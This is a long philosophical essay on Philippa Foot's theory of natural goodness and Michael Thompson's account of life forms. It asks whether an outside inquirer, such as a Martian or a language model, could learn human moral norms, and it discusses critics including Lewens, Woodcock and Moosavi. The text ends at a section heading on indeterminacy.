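# Natural goodness and whether a non-human inquirer could know how humans should live

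## What is natural goodness?

Natural goodness is the soundness of a living thing as a member of its kind. An oak with deep roots is sound as an oak, and a cat born blind has something wrong with it as a cat, whatever anyone wants from oaks or cats. The British philosopher Philippa Foot (1920–2010) set out the idea in *Natural Goodness* (2001) and used it to explain morality. On her view, a just person is sound as a human being in the same way, and injustice is a natural defect, like shallow roots in an oak but much more complicated. In Philosophy Experiments' 2002 interview *The Natural*, she described natural goodness as "what any living thing needs for its particular life". Much of the theory of living things behind the book comes from her former student Michael Thompson. Philosophers call the position neo-Aristotelian naturalism because it ties ethics to human nature, as Aristotle did.

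If Foot is right, moral norms are facts about the human life form. A life form, in Thompson's sense, is the kind of living thing an individual belongs to, understood as a characteristic way of living rather than as a population. People routinely learn such facts about other life forms. A zoologist, for example, can tell a healthy jellyfish from a damaged one. Could a non-human inquirer likewise learn how humans should live?

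Two kinds of outside observer make the question vivid. One is the Martian of philosophers' examples, a living thing of another kind, with its own needs and perhaps its own way of reasoning about what to do. The other is a language model, an AI system that learns to predict how a text continues from a vast amount of human writing, and that its developers then train further to answer and act in ways they prefer. A Martian would first see human bodies and behaviour and would have to work out what people were saying. A language model starts with human language, including most of what people have written about promises and cowardice, but it does not grow, feed or reproduce. Neither is a participant in human life, meaning someone who lives that life and acts on its norms. What either could discover depends on what kind of fact Foot thinks there is to find.

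### How "good" depends on its noun

Foot begins from Peter Geach's short 1956 paper *Good and Evil*, which divides adjectives into two groups. "Red" belongs to the first. If I can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, then between us we know that it is a red car. We could not learn that something is a good car in this way, with one of us establishing that it is good and the other that it is a car. "Good" belongs to the second group, which Geach called attributive, because its meaning depends on the noun it describes. "Big" does too, since a big flea is not a big animal. Hacker-Wright's *Philippa Foot's Metaethics* (2021) retells a joke Foot used to make the same point. She would hold up a scrap of paper, ask her audience whether it was good, and offer to pass it round for closer inspection. The audience could have tested a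 toaster by toasting bread, but inspecting the scrap more closely would not tell them whether it was good.

It does not follow that "good" has a different meaning for every noun. Geach compared it with "the square of". There is no single number by which we can multiply every number to get its square, yet each number has exactly one square. Similarly, once we know what kind of thing we are talking about, we know what would make one good, whatever our tastes. In his example, someone who understood cricket but did not care about it could say what makes a good wicket to bat on, which is a small case of an outsider knowing a norm.

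Geach opposed philosophers who held that we use "good" chiefly to commend a thing or to advise choosing it. Land reports in *Natural Goodness in Philippa Foot* that Foot had her own objection to such views. They would have to treat a remark about an organism's good traits as a remark about which traits to choose if one were that organism, which she thought absurd. A forester who calls an oak's roots good, for example, is not advising anyone on what roots to have.

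People gave wickets and toasters their purposes, but Geach admitted that the step from "man" to "good man" is much harder. Foot approaches it through living things. She distinguishes natural goodness, which a plant or animal has in itself and in its parts, from the secondary goodness of whatever is good for it, such as the right soil. Hacker-Wright uses this distinction to answer an objection from the philosopher Charles Pigden. Pigden argued that a nuclear missile in perfect working order seems bad but is not a bad missile, so "bad" must have a use that doesn't depend on a noun. Hacker-Wright replies that the missile is bad for human beings, or else that no human being can use it and act well. The reply seems right as far as it goes, but both versions depend on a standard of what is good or bad for humans, or of being good or bad as a human, and Foot still has to show where that standard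 comes from.

### Sentences about a kind

For living things in general, Foot borrows Thompson's answer, which starts from a kind of sentence common in field guides and nature documentaries, such as "The bobcat breeds in spring" or "The domestic cat has four legs". Thompson, in *The Representation of Life* (1995), calls these natural-historical judgments. Their subject is a kind of living thing, which he illustrates with a documentary about bobcats. If the cubs die of distemper, the film-maker can finish the summer with another family of bobcats and deceive no one. She could not do that if she were filming the biography of one litter.

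Thompson thinks we rely on judgments of this type even when we describe a single organism. A bacterium reproduces when it divides, but when a cell divides in a condor or a human being, the animal is growing or maintaining itself. We can't tell from the division alone which of these is happening, so anyone who describes it as reproduction already relies on some idea of how that kind of creature lives.

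Natural-historical judgments are odd in that exceptions don't make them false. "Human beings shed their first teeth" is true although some people keep a few of theirs, so it cannot mean that every human being does. Nor can "The S does F" mean that most S's do F. The mayfly breeds shortly before dying, but most mayflies die long before they can breed. Elizabeth Anscombe, Foot's colleague at Oxford, made the point with adult teeth. Human beings have 32, and this is true of the species even though the average among actual people is lower.

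A logical test also distinguishes natural-historical judgments from statistical ones. If the S is F and the S is G, then the S is both F and G. But if 60 per cent of a population has one trait and 60 per cent has another, as few as 20 per cent may have both. Thompson remarks that "nobody's perfect", since joining enough natural-historical judgments together produces a description that is true of the kind but fits no individual who has ever lived.

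Thompson argues that adding "other things being equal" does not explain a judgment such as "the bobcat breeds in spring". The phrase means "unless something interferes", and we must already know how bobcats live to know what counts as interference. Bobcat cubs develop if their mother nurses them and die if she leaves them alone. To count her absence as the interference, rather than her nursing, we must already know that young bobcats, unlike caterpillars, do not set off and feed by themselves. If Thompson is right, a natural-historical judgment expresses an understanding of a way of living, and no tally of individuals will replace it. Whether modern biology leaves room for such judgments has long been disputed.

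The step to evaluation is then short. Lott (2018), in *Foot's Grammar of Goodness*, works it through with an elephant named Annie:

- The Asian elephant has four legs.
- Annie is an Asian elephant and has three.
- So Annie is defective with respect to her legs.

Calling Annie "defective" means that she lacks something that belongs to the life of her kind, not that she is to blame. She would still be defective if a disease had taken a leg from every elephant alive. Thompson contrasts this with the rule that if most A's are F and this A is not F, then this A is odd. Being odd in that sense is not a defect, because what most A's do has little bearing on how any one of them should be.

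As it stands, the rule counts too many things as defects. A field guide will mention both a blue tit's wings and the blue patch on its head, but Foot denied that a blue tit without the patch is defective. She therefore counts only features that play a part in the life of the species. Moosavi, in *Neo-Aristotelian naturalism as ethical naturalism*, contrasts the patch with the peacock's tail, which attracts mates, so a peacock with a drab tail does have a defect. If the patch also turned out to attract mates, Foot would be wrong about blue tits, but her principle would still hold. So the first premise of the argument about Annie must state a feature that elephants have because of what it does in their lives, such as legs, which carry them to food and water.

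A part of this sort does not depend on anybody's intentions. Thompson imagines a divine mind that creates a furry species in order to have plenty of pink fur along the banks of a river in Pennsylvania. That purpose would make no difference to what the fur does for the animals. A sound animal can also be unlucky. In Foot's example, the swiftest deer gets ahead of the others and so falls into the hunter's trap. Lott argues that the trap is bad for the deer, precisely because it stops the deer from running and feeding as deer do, and that the deer's speed is not what harms it. The distinction matters for people too, since honest people sometimes come to harm through their honesty.

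### From roots to the will

Foot moves from plants to morality in stages, beginning with roots and then the senses. The standard for eyesight depends on the life form, so being unable to see a tomato ripen is a defect in a human being but not in a house cat. She then turns to capacities of mind. In *Philippa Foot's Theory of Natural Goodness*, Levy (2009) gives the inability to learn language or to work with others as human defects on Foot's account. Foot proposes to judge a person's exercise of practical reason, the power to act on considerations, against the human life form in the same way, which makes vices defects of the will. Levy calls this last step the more controversial one. A reader may accept the earlier steps and still doubt that a liar is defective in the way a short-sighted person is.

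The best support for the step is Anscombe's work on promising. It uses what Foot named Aristotelian necessity, which is the sense in which we need something if we cannot have some good without it. *Aristotelian Necessity* (Vogler, 2020) takes the definition from Thomas Aquinas, who illustrated it with two of Aristotle's cases. A sick man needs to take his medicine, and a merchant needs to sail to the island of Aegina to collect his money. The merchant would survive if he stayed at home, but he needs the voyage to get a good he cannot get otherwise.

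Anscombe (1969), in *On Promising and its Justice*, asked what makes a promise binding. Nieswandt (2016), in *Anscombe on the Sources of Normativity*, shows that the question is harder than it looks. A promise is a sign that creates a duty just by being given. Breaking one is wrong because one promised, but a promise is itself explained as something it is wrong to break. The Scottish philosopher David Hume had noticed this circle, and Anscombe illustrated it with an invented verb, "to blip". Suppose I blip that I will fetch the children, and that to blip is to make it an offence not to do what I said. The offence can only be described as going against a blip. Someone who did not already have the practice could not learn from this why they should care.

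On Nieswandt's reconstruction, Anscombe avoids the circularity by separating two kinds of necessity. The first exists only within the practice of promising, where a promise binds much as the rules of chess bind a player whose king is in check. The second is the human need for the practice itself. People depend on one another for much of what they need, often at a later time and out of sight, and they cannot get most of it by force. A creature that lived alone from birth would have no use for promises, but humans need them, and this need is of the same general type as the wolf's need to hunt in a pack.

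The argument about Annie has a human counterpart. Human beings need to be able to bind themselves by their word, and someone who is not moved by a promise lacks what this requires. The lack is in the will, since the person may see, hear and calculate perfectly well.

A sceptic will answer that the practice of promising survives a few cheats, and that the cheat benefits. Foot can reply that natural goodness does not depend on what benefits the individual. A bee that stings may serve the nest while harming itself, yet a bee that could not sting would be defective. A trait can therefore be part of an individual's soundness even when others get the benefit. To show that the cheat has a reason to stop, Foot also needs her claims about practical reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), she allowed that a trivial promise may give way to an unexpected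 chance to fulfil an old and cherished wish. Vogler notes that Anscombe herself came to insist that crucial aspects of ethics do not fit the model of Aristotelian necessity.

### What practical reason changes

Foot took the good of a plant or animal species to consist in self-maintenance and reproduction. If human beings differed from bobcats only in having more capacities to sustain, the same standard would apply to them, and a nun or a couple who decided against having children would be defective. Foot rejected this conclusion. She wrote that being unable to reproduce is a defect in a human being, but that choosing childlessness or celibacy is not for that reason a defective choice, "because human good is not the same as plant or animal good".

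Evaluating humans differs from evaluating other living things because of the way humans act. An animal goes after the good thing it sees, whereas a human being goes after what he or she sees *as* good, and so acts on some idea of what is worth doing. Foot described this as a sea change in how evaluation works. Having children becomes something to weigh along with friendship, work or a religious vocation, and a person's will is sound if he or she weighs such things well. The same change makes blame possible, since a person is responsible for a cruel decision in a way that a geranium is not responsible for its pale leaves.

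Foot's hardest case is a farm boy from the Sudetenland, a German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia, whom the Nazis condemned to death because he would not join the SS. He wrote to his family that he would rather die than stain his conscience. His choice was disastrous for his survival. It is also hard to explain on theories in which a rational person maximises the satisfaction of desires, because he may have wanted very much to live. Foot judged the choice rational and held that any theory implying otherwise was flawed. She reasoned from what a person of good will does to what counts as good reasoning, and critics who want an independent test of rationality will think she reversed the proper order.

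Survival and reproduction give a zoologist a rough guide to which features of an animal matter, but they do not settle ethical questions about human beings. "Reasoning well" cannot replace that guide unless we specify what it involves, since everyone is in favour of reasoning well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets the view as specifying this through human needs, so that a person who ignores what humans need is not reasoning well, even though no need dictates a particular action. Moosavi adds that defenders of the view do not expect the sciences to give a full account of human flourishing, which means living well as a member of the human life form. An outside observer would therefore need some other way of telling which human needs matter and how much.

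### Thompson's three levels

Such an observer may be able to accept some parts of the theory but not others. In *Three Degrees of Natural Goodness*, Thompson complains that Foot's critics conflate claims of very different strength, and that she made this easy for them. He sorts the claims into three levels, each presupposing the one before.

Thompson calls the first level logical Footianism. It contains the account of life forms and natural-historical judgments, and the claim that it is possible for practical reason to characterise a life form as wings characterise the dove. Any creature that reasons about action must be able to do one thing because it will help with another. Thompson can imagine a species whose members reason only in this way, about how to get what their appetites make them want, and he names this form of life after Hume. He can also imagine a species whose members do things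 simply because they promised to. At this level, Foot claims only that a species that reasons about action need not be of the Humean kind. She also disagrees with Kant, who on Thompson's reading thought that any being capable of practical reasoning must be capable of acting on universal law.

Local Footianism adds that human beings in fact belong to the second sort. The evidence is that, in everyday talk, people call a choice foolish or wrong, and advise against it, without first finding out what the chooser wants. Someone could accept the first level and still reject this one by arguing that human life happens to be the Humean kind and that the way we talk is misleading.

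Substantive Footianism is a view about which considerations count. Foot held that a human being who reasons well acts on justice, benevolence and prudence, even when they conflict with other aims. Callicles and Thrasymachus, who defend injustice in Plato's dialogues, for the most part disagree with her only about this. Thompson reads them as agreeing that human reason does more than serve appetite but denying that a sound human being responds to justice. He adds that Thomas Hobbes's account of humans might be true of some other intelligent species, whose only consideration beyond means and ends would be prudence.

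Foot also imagines Martians in *Natural Goodness* (2001), and they fit the first level exactly. They do not think in terms of good and bad. They land in a rain forest, knowing nothing of humans, and come to see that describing the plants and animals around them takes sentences with a special logical form. They then start to talk about living things as we do. These Martians could identify a stunted orchid or a lame tapir without knowing what a promise is. To reach the second level, they would have to meet people and follow their arguments. A language model has an advantage here, because people conduct so many of those arguments in writing. The third level is harder for both. A record of people treating justice as a reason does not settle whether a sound human being would, since Thrasymachus heard the same talk and drew the opposite conclusion. Thompson thinks this knowledge has to come "from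 inside", and that no one properly learns it by closely studying human life.

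## How does a naturalist learn the norms of a life form?

A naturalist learns the norms of a life form by watching its members. In *Apprehending Human Form*, Thompson imagines a jellyfish expert who dives on a distant reef and finds a tiny jelly with too many mouths, short tentacles, and a bell (the upper part) so thin that it spreads over the rest like an umbrella. She takes it for a deformed cross jelly, a species she knows, and wonders whether something in the water has damaged it. Then she finds that the reef is full of jellies like it, and so is a second reef many miles to the south, too far away for the same pollution to have reached. She concludes that she has found a new species and names it the umbrella jelly.

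The diver has reversed her opinion of the first specimen, though the specimen has not changed. It would have been a badly deformed cross jelly, but it is a sound umbrella jelly, apart perhaps from a few broken tentacles. She corrected her mistake about its soundness by looking at more animals.

### Five forms of judgment

By now the diver can make judgments of five forms, which Thompson sets out as sentences with blanks to fill in. Her notes might contain one of each:

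- Membership: "This is an umbrella jelly."
- Natural history: "The umbrella jelly has 144 tentacles."
- Description of an individual: "This umbrella jelly is swimming upwards."
- Defect: "This umbrella jelly is defective in that it lacks a tentacle."
- General standard: "An umbrella jelly is defective if it lacks a tentacle."

Two of these are evaluations, and she reaches them the same way she reached the others. Once she knows that the animal has 144 tentacles, she can see that one is missing, and once she knows how the bell contracts, she can see that this one contracts badly. The general standards follow the natural history so closely that Thompson describes them as the same content in evaluative terms. He compares the five forms to the outlines in a child's colouring book. The diver starts with the same outlines a fern expert would, and fills them in entirely from observation.

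People also judge living things by their own tastes, which can conflict with judgments about whether those things are defective. In one of Thompson's examples, a tree that is badly deformed as a Japanese black pine wins a prize at a bonsai exhibition.

### Individual and kind

The diver's knowledge of individuals and her knowledge of the kind depend on each other. When a jelly rises through the water, it may be swimming or drifting on a current, and she needs to know how umbrella jellies swim to tell which. When its bell contracts, it may be travelling or reacting to a predator. If she dissects a specimen that never reproduced, she can still identify its reproductive organs because she has seen what such organs do in others. She cannot even say where the animal ends without assuming that the tentacles are part of it and not parasites.

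The naturalist needs to know the kind in order to describe the individuals from which she learns about it. This circularity is harmless as long as she can revise her view of the individual in light of the kind, and her view of the kind in light of further individuals. Thompson argues that even with her first specimen, she already thinks of the tentacles and the bell as having a place in "this kind of jelly", whichever kind that is. She wrongly called the tentacles stunted because her guess about the kind was wrong, and she discovered the mistake from later specimens.

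Woodcock (2018) argues in *Aristotelian Naturalism vs. Mutants, Aliens, and the Great Red Dragon* that Foot's defenders are committed to a less empirical picture. He considers an early emu with unusually small wings. It is defective if we think of its kind as a flying bird, but if we think of its kind as flightless, its wings are an economical use of limited resources. Woodcock concludes that, on the defenders' view, we partly create the norms we apply, because we choose how to conceive of the life form. Yet he also quotes two defenders, Daniel Groll and Micah Lott, who insist that learning about a life form "requires actual fieldwork".

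The umbrella jelly case supports Groll and Lott. The diver had judged the specimen deformed, and the southern reef gave her good reason to think she was wrong, so she did not just choose to regard it as sound. The first small-winged emu is harder because there is no other population to compare it with, and an observer might have to wait many generations to learn whether it was deformed or the start of a new way of living. That is a good reason to expect borderline cases, but it doesn't show that naturalists invent the norms in the clear ones. It also leaves open what would make either description of the emu true.

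### Why the result is not a statistic

The figure of 144 tentacles for the umbrella jelly, like that of 32 teeth for adult humans, is not an average, even though the diver learned it by looking at many jellies. Her account of the life cycle is even further from an average. She writes that the egg becomes a polyp, the polyp becomes a medusa (the free-swimming adult), and the adult lays hundreds of eggs. Thompson remarks that if most eggs completed the cycle, the seas would soon fill with "gelatinous goo". Suppose, for simplicity, that each female lays 400 eggs in her life and that the population stays level. On average, two of the 400 then survive to replace their parents, and the other 99.5 per cent die before they can breed.

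The biologists Karen Oberhauser and Michelle Solensky write, for example, that all monarch butterflies go through five larval stages, shedding their skin between stages. They also report that in several studies over 90 per cent of monarchs died as eggs or larvae. These statements are consistent because the first describes how a monarch develops and the second describes how often something cuts that development short. An entomologist can learn the course of development from the few that survive, by seeing how each stage prepares for the next. Finding many more dead caterpillars would change her mortality figures but not her account of the five stages.

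How common a feature is among individuals still matters as evidence. *The Representation of Life* concedes that many of the features in a natural history must be present in many individuals. Denying this would mean treating the life form as independent of the animals. But this does not establish how common any particular feature has to be.

The same essay gives a reason to think that an observer's circumstances need not distort what she learns. When people say that water is a liquid, they mean at temperatures that are normal for people. Nothing about water makes those temperatures normal, and a Martian from a colder planet could just as reasonably call water a solid. Bobcats also breed only under certain conditions, which might include living well above sea level. But these conditions are part of how bobcats live and are listed in a field guide, so the Martian would have to learn the same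 facts about altitude that we did.

### The linguist

Thompson compares the diver with a linguist who is studying a language from the outside, an analogy that Darwin had already drawn. The linguist classes certain people as speakers of the language, and she works out what its words mean. This is her counterpart to natural history, and it lets her describe individuals, for example by reporting that this man is telling his neighbour that it snowed yesterday. (In the comparison, a life form corresponds to the language and not to the community that speaks it.)

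The linguist also evaluates last. If she knows that no snow fell, she can say the man's statement is false. If she completes a theory of the language, she can say under what conditions any of its sentences is true. For French, such a theory would imply that "il neige" is true if and only if it is snowing.

A linguist who can do this need not be a participant in the speakers' life, and she may never have used their language to buy bread or quarrel with anyone. But her position differs from that of the diver, who can judge tentacles although she has none. The linguist judges whether statements are true, and she brings that standard from her own language, in which she has been making statements, and getting some wrong, since childhood.

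Thompson adds that the linguist can call a statement true or false only if she knows about its subject. If the statement is about snow, she can look out of the window. If the man says his brother treated him unjustly, her theory may imply that his word applies to unjust acts, but she also needs some idea of which acts are unjust. A human linguist already has one. A Martian linguist could learn when people use the word and what they infer from it, but might still be unable to say whether the man was right about his brother. So the comparison gives more support to an outside observer's claim to understand what people say about justice than to a claim to know what is just.

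### Teeth, eyes and actions

We learn much of what we know about human beings by the diver's method. Thompson considers the knowledge of doctors and dentists formally no different from knowledge of umbrella jellies. A dentist knows where the molars sit in a human jaw, sees that one is coming through, and can tell that its neighbour has decayed. She doesn't rely on having human teeth herself to know this, so a Martian could learn it the same way. A Martian could also find out which colours people distinguish and what they use the ability for, and so identify people with poor colour vision. Human language would take longer to learn, but a Martian could use the linguist's methods.

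Thompson thinks he could establish through a telescope that Martians think and act on concepts, and that a Martian could establish the same about humans. Humans may know this about themselves in another way, but the Martian would know the same fact.

A naturalist has to do more to learn the norms of a life form's actions than those of its organs. *The Representation of Life* gives the example of someone who dissects a live frog and asks why the heart contracts. The answer is that the heart circulates the blood, and it would be the same for any other frog in the laboratory. The paper contrasts this with asking why a man has stepped behind a pillar. He may be avoiding a professor to whom he owes a paper, but the next man behind a pillar will probably have a different reason. An observer of human life must therefore learn many people's reasons before generalising about the considerations humans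 act on. Anthropologists do this among other humans, and nothing so far rules out a patient Martian doing it too.

### Reasons among Martians

The serious difficulty is knowing which considerations a sound human being would act on. On Foot's theory, this is a fact about the human life form, and Thompson thinks the corresponding fact could be quite different for another intelligent species. He compares our ignorance of what Martians would have reason to do with our ignorance of how well a sound Martian would see, if Martians have eyes at all, and writes that "the mind goes blank at the approach of the question." Considerations of justice might have no place in Martian life. Foot and her allies hold that Thrasymachus was wrong about humans, but Thompson suggests they should grant that he might be exactly right about Martians. Martians who had never met us would presumably be just as ignorant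 about our reasons.

The comparison with eyesight suggests that we could learn the norms of Martian life from a long stay on Mars. We do not know what good Martian eyesight is because nobody has examined a Martian, and the diver did not know what was good for umbrella jellies before her dive. Woodcock suggests, on the naturalist's behalf, that a visitor might begin where the two species' norms of practical reason overlap. The norms could overlap, despite their differences, if both species cooperate in similar ways to survive and reproduce. A Martian that depended on other Martians might then recognise what promises do for humans, even if its own species did not make them.

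Naturalists also have a theoretical reason to want the ignorance to be curable. Frey (2018), in *How to Be an Ethical Naturalist*, argues that if moral norms are facts about a life form, then knowledge of them must be "potentially accessible to a non-human knower". She thinks this distinguishes naturalism from constructivism, the view that moral reality depends on our practical judgments about it. But Frey also requires naturalists to explain how the norms guide a person who is deciding what to do, and she finds that they have met one requirement only by failing the other. Those who stress objective norms of the species do not show how those norms enter into deliberation, while those who stress the knowledge that a virtuous person has through good character do not show how it is knowledge of a fact that an outsider could share.

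Other passages in Thompson point to a limit that no amount of observation would remove. He writes that we can judge which practical thoughts are sound in a human being only by using our own basic judgments about what makes sense and what could be a reason, which each of us gets from upbringing and reflection. In his essay on the three levels of Foot's theory, Thompson adds that the general human practice of treating justice as a reason is part of what makes it true that justice is one. An observer could see this practice, but would also see people ignore justice, and would have to work out whether those people are defective, like the jelly with the broken tentacle.

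Suppose a Martian watches two market traders whose customers overpay them. One returns the extra money and the other keeps it, and both go home and eat. The diver could recognise a damaged mouth because it failed to take in food, and feeding plainly belongs to the life of a jelly, but the Martian has no such sign of which trader is defective. It may notice that markets collapse when too many traders cheat, but Thrasymachus could accept that and still think the trader who kept the money is the sounder human being. Anyone who thinks the Martian could overcome its ignorance has to explain what else it should observe.

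## What makes a claim about a life form true?

More observation will help the Martian judge the two market traders only if there is a fact about which of them is defective. We can also ask what makes the diver's simpler claims true, since "The umbrella jelly has 144 tentacles" is neither an average nor a statement about every jelly. Thompson argues that anyone who recognises living things must rely on such claims. One of his most careful critics accepts this argument but still denies that there are life forms.

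### Recognising something as alive

In *The Representation of Life*, Thompson questions whether an observer could pick out the living things on a planet before asking what kinds they belong to. Biology textbooks encourage the idea that this is possible by listing signs of life. Helena Curtis's *Biology* lists seven, including that living things are highly organised, that they grow and develop, and that they reproduce. Thompson thinks such signs work only for readers who already have living things in mind. A fresh corpse is physically almost as organised as the animal was an hour earlier, and a rubbish heap grows. A Mars probe might sensibly test for DNA, but if all life turned out to contain it, we would have learned how few materials in the universe can make up living things, not what being alive is.

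Thompson's own argument runs in three steps:

1. To think of something as alive is to think of it as going through some process of life, such as digesting, hunting or reproducing. An observer who could find no such process in an object would have no reason to call it alive.
2. To recognise a process of life, she needs some idea of how that kind of thing lives, because physics and chemistry alone do not tell her which process she is watching. Cell division, for example, is reproduction in an amoeba but maintenance in a horse. Chemically different events can also amount to the same process in different creatures.
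3. So to recognise anything as alive, she must think of it as belonging to some life form.

The idea she needs in the second step can have very little content, like the diver's first thought of "this kind of jelly". The argument is about the form her thoughts must take, and she still has to watch the creatures to learn how they live.

In *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism and the Evolutionary Objection*, Moosavi doubts that we can learn what living things are like from an argument about how we think. People commonly assume that a moving object needs something to keep it moving, and Newton's physics replaced that assumption. Chemists attributed the peculiarities of organic compounds to a vital force until they obtained the same compounds from non-living sources. Thinking in terms of life forms might be another habit that science will drop.

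Two of Foot's defenders, Lockhart and Lott, answer that technical biology still makes natural-historical judgments. They picked an article from the journal *Cell*, more or less at random, about the protein skeleton beneath the membrane of pigs' red blood cells. It describes what each part of the skeleton does for the cell. They point out that the researchers would have no reason to retract the article if a disease deformed this skeleton in 99 per cent of pigs. The article is good evidence that natural-historical judgments appear in technical biology as well as in nature documentaries, but one article cannot show that biology must always proceed this way. Moosavi notes that an influential theory defines evolution as change in the frequency of genes, without mentioning organisms.

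### Sixty or a hundred and ten?

The philosopher Tim Lewens grants Thompson's argument, and in a 2016 talk, *Species Natures*, he said that critics had given it too little credit. In a later article, also called *Species Natures*, he objects that the argument does not tell us which natural-historical judgments are true. Foot and Thompson deny that we can settle this by counting individuals or by tracing how a species evolved, and Lewens asks what else could settle it. Someone might claim that "the human lives to 110". Hardly anyone lives that long, but this doesn't refute the claim, since "the mayfly breeds" is true even though most mayflies die before they can. Perhaps everyone who dies at 90 is defective. If someone else maintains that the human lives to 60, what fact would decide between the two claims?

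Lockhart and Lott reply that a natural-historical judgment is true when the world contains the parts and processes it describes. For example, "The zebra's kidneys help balance the fluid in its body" is true because zebras have kidneys that do this, while "The zebra's kidneys store its sperm" is false because they don't. Foot and Thompson have always held that such judgments do not follow from how common a trait is or from a species' ancestry. To turn this into an objection, Lewens would need to show that no other facts are relevant, but the zebra example suggests that others are.

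They think both claims about the human lifespan are false. Sea otters have no blubber and keep warm with fur that has between 600,000 and 1,000,000 hair follicles per square inch. An otter with 900,000 is not defective, but one with 100,000 would be, and presumably could not stay warm. The whole range is characteristic of otters. Similarly, "the human" does not live to an exact age, but it is plainly false that the human lives to four, since a four-year-old has not finished developing.

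The answer works well for otters because cold water sets a lower limit. It also removes false precision from the question about human lifespan. But it leaves open where the range for human lives begins and ends, and people who disagree about that would have to discuss what the later years contribute to a human life. It helps even less with the traders, because Thrasymachus and Foot disagree about whether the trader who keeps the money falls within the sound range.

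Lewens describes a harder case in which two naturalists disagree over whether it is characteristic of chimpanzees to kill newborns. In 1999 the primatologists Arcadi and Wrangham could not say what role the killings played in chimpanzee life, because the killers, the victims and what happened to the bodies varied so much. In 2020 Lowe and colleagues used 24 years of data from the Budongo Forest in Uganda to test four explanations. For example, chimpanzees that killed infants for meat should eat the whole body, and males that killed infants to mate sooner should spare their own offspring. The evidence best supported the mating explanation, in which a male benefits from killing an infant because its mother does not ovulate while she is nursing.

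Lockhart and Lott conclude that the evidence in 1999 was incomplete, but that this is no reason to think there was no fact to find. They are right that fieldwork can decide between rival accounts of what a behaviour does. But the result is awkward for Foot. If killing infants plays a part in how male chimpanzees reproduce, then a male that never did it might count as defective. We could perhaps accept this about chimpanzees, but not about human beings.

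### Do we project life forms onto nature?

Lewens calls his alternative Kantian projectivism. He imagines an embryologist studying eggs, some of which are never fertilised, and embryos, some of which die early or develop in unusual ways. She cannot explain every outcome separately, so she treats one course of development as the proper one and organises her research around it. Lewens thinks biology would be practically impossible without such standards, but that there need be no fact about which course is proper. In nature, he writes, there are "only token organisms with spectacular variability". On this view, biologists need the idea of a life form to do their research, but they don't find life forms in nature.

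Lockhart and Lott object that the embryologist begins with eggs and sperm. Calling a cell an egg already describes its part in the reproduction of some kind of creature. So, by the argument Lewens has granted, the embryologist must have had a life form in mind before she was supposed to project one. This defeats the version of projectivism in which we first encounter organisms and then sort them by our own standards.

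A bolder projectivist could say that we also project the difference between living and non-living things. Lockhart and Lott admit that perhaps nothing in Foot or Thompson rules this out. They reply that the difference between a plant and a rock seems real, and that anyone who denies it needs to give an argument. That is reasonable, but it establishes less than Foot needs. They also accept that there may be no fact of the matter about some very detailed questions, even though it is true that humans have one heart. Foot needs "human beings keep their promises" to be as factual as the claim about the heart.

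### The evolutionary objection

Many philosophers of biology accept the selected-effect account, on which a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Human hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped our ancestors to leave descendants. A diseased heart still has this function but performs it badly. The account also distinguishes a trait's function from a lucky side effect. If natural goodness meant performing such functions well, it would clearly belong to the natural world, and a Martian could study it using fossils and genes.

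The trouble is that selection may have favoured behaviour we judge to be wrong. Moosavi collects examples from critics. Woodcock argued that the most effective ways to keep free-riders out of a group of altruists involve prejudice against outsiders. Chrisoula Andreou cited theories that mothers who kill infants of one sex promote survival and reproduction by doing so, and Elijah Millgram cited the claim that selection has disposed men to rape in some circumstances. Other scholars dispute some of these findings. But Moosavi thinks the findings of better research would be very unlikely to match our moral judgments either, since we did not form those judgments by studying what selection favours.

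If Foot's defenders refuse to define natural goodness by selection, they face the other half of a dilemma that Woodcock (2006) sets out in *Philippa Foot's Virtue Ethics Has an Achilles' Heel*. Either Foot's theory approves of objectionable behaviour, or it excludes such behaviour by tacitly relying on an independent ethical standard, which leaves it unclear what nature contributes. A looser biological idea of human nature would not help. According to Lewens, in *Human nature*, the only respectable one covers whatever dispositions our species reliably has, and it offers no ethical guidance in debates about human enhancement. Jessy Jordan accepts that Foot's standard is not grounded in what is empirically typical of humans but denies that this is a fatal weakness.

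Moosavi thinks the theory can still be naturalistic if it meets two conditions. Moral goodness must be the same kind of goodness that oaks and seals have, and the goodness of oaks and seals must be a real part of nature. William FitzPatrick's objection threatens the second condition. He holds that the parts and behaviour of organisms function ultimately to spread genes, whether or not the organism benefits. For example, male elephant seals fight for control of females, sometimes to the death, because the males that fight leave more offspring.

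Lott answers that reproducing is part of a seal's flourishing, so the fights may be too, even though they hurt. FitzPatrick has a better example in ant colonies, where the queen and the sterile workers struggle over the ratio of males to females. This struggle has an evolutionary function, although it doesn't increase the reproduction of either the individual or the colony. If all biological functions are like this, biologists can describe them without the idea of flourishing.

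### Functions in a body that maintains itself

Moosavi replies in *From Biological Functions to Natural Goodness* with a different theory, the organisational account. A heart circulates blood, which feeds the body's cells and removes their waste, and some of those cells make up the heart. The heart therefore helps maintain the body that maintains it. On the organisational account, this contribution is the heart's function, whatever its evolutionary history. Selection explains why hearts exist, while the body's self-maintenance explains why a particular heart continues to exist. Moosavi accepts the selected-effect account, but she argues that physiologists and anatomists also need the organisational one because they study what organs do now.

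On the organisational account as it stands, too many things count as functions. The philosopher Justin Garson gives the example of panic disorder. An attack leaves a person worried about having another and alert to flutters in her chest, which makes another more likely. She also avoids the place where it happened, so she has fewer chances to learn that her fears are false. These responses help keep the disorder going, but doctors regard it as a malfunction. Moosavi concludes that a function must do the organism some good.

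Moosavi argues that this good cannot just be survival. In Laron syndrome, the body does not respond to growth hormone. People with the condition are very short and prone to obesity, but they seem to have a normal lifespan and a much lower risk of cancer and type 2 diabetes. Doctors still treat the unresponsive receptors as defective. Moosavi explains this by arguing that growth is part of human flourishing. She concludes that biologists who say an organ works well rely on some idea of what flourishing is for that kind of organism.

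The example is not decisive, because a supporter of the selected-effect account can say that the receptors fail to do what selection favoured, and so reach the same verdict without mentioning flourishing. Panic disorder is a stronger example, but only against those who try to define organisational functions in purely causal terms. If Moosavi is right, Foot's idea of function has a place in biology, and the theory can still be called naturalistic.

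If human flourishing requires virtue, as Foot's followers hold, then violence conflicts with it and is not a natural good. But Moosavi agrees with them that physiology cannot show that flourishing requires virtue, because judging what counts as a good reason for acting lies outside empirical science. The Martian may therefore get the idea of flourishing from biology but be unable to learn from it which trader flourishes.

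### Indeterminacy

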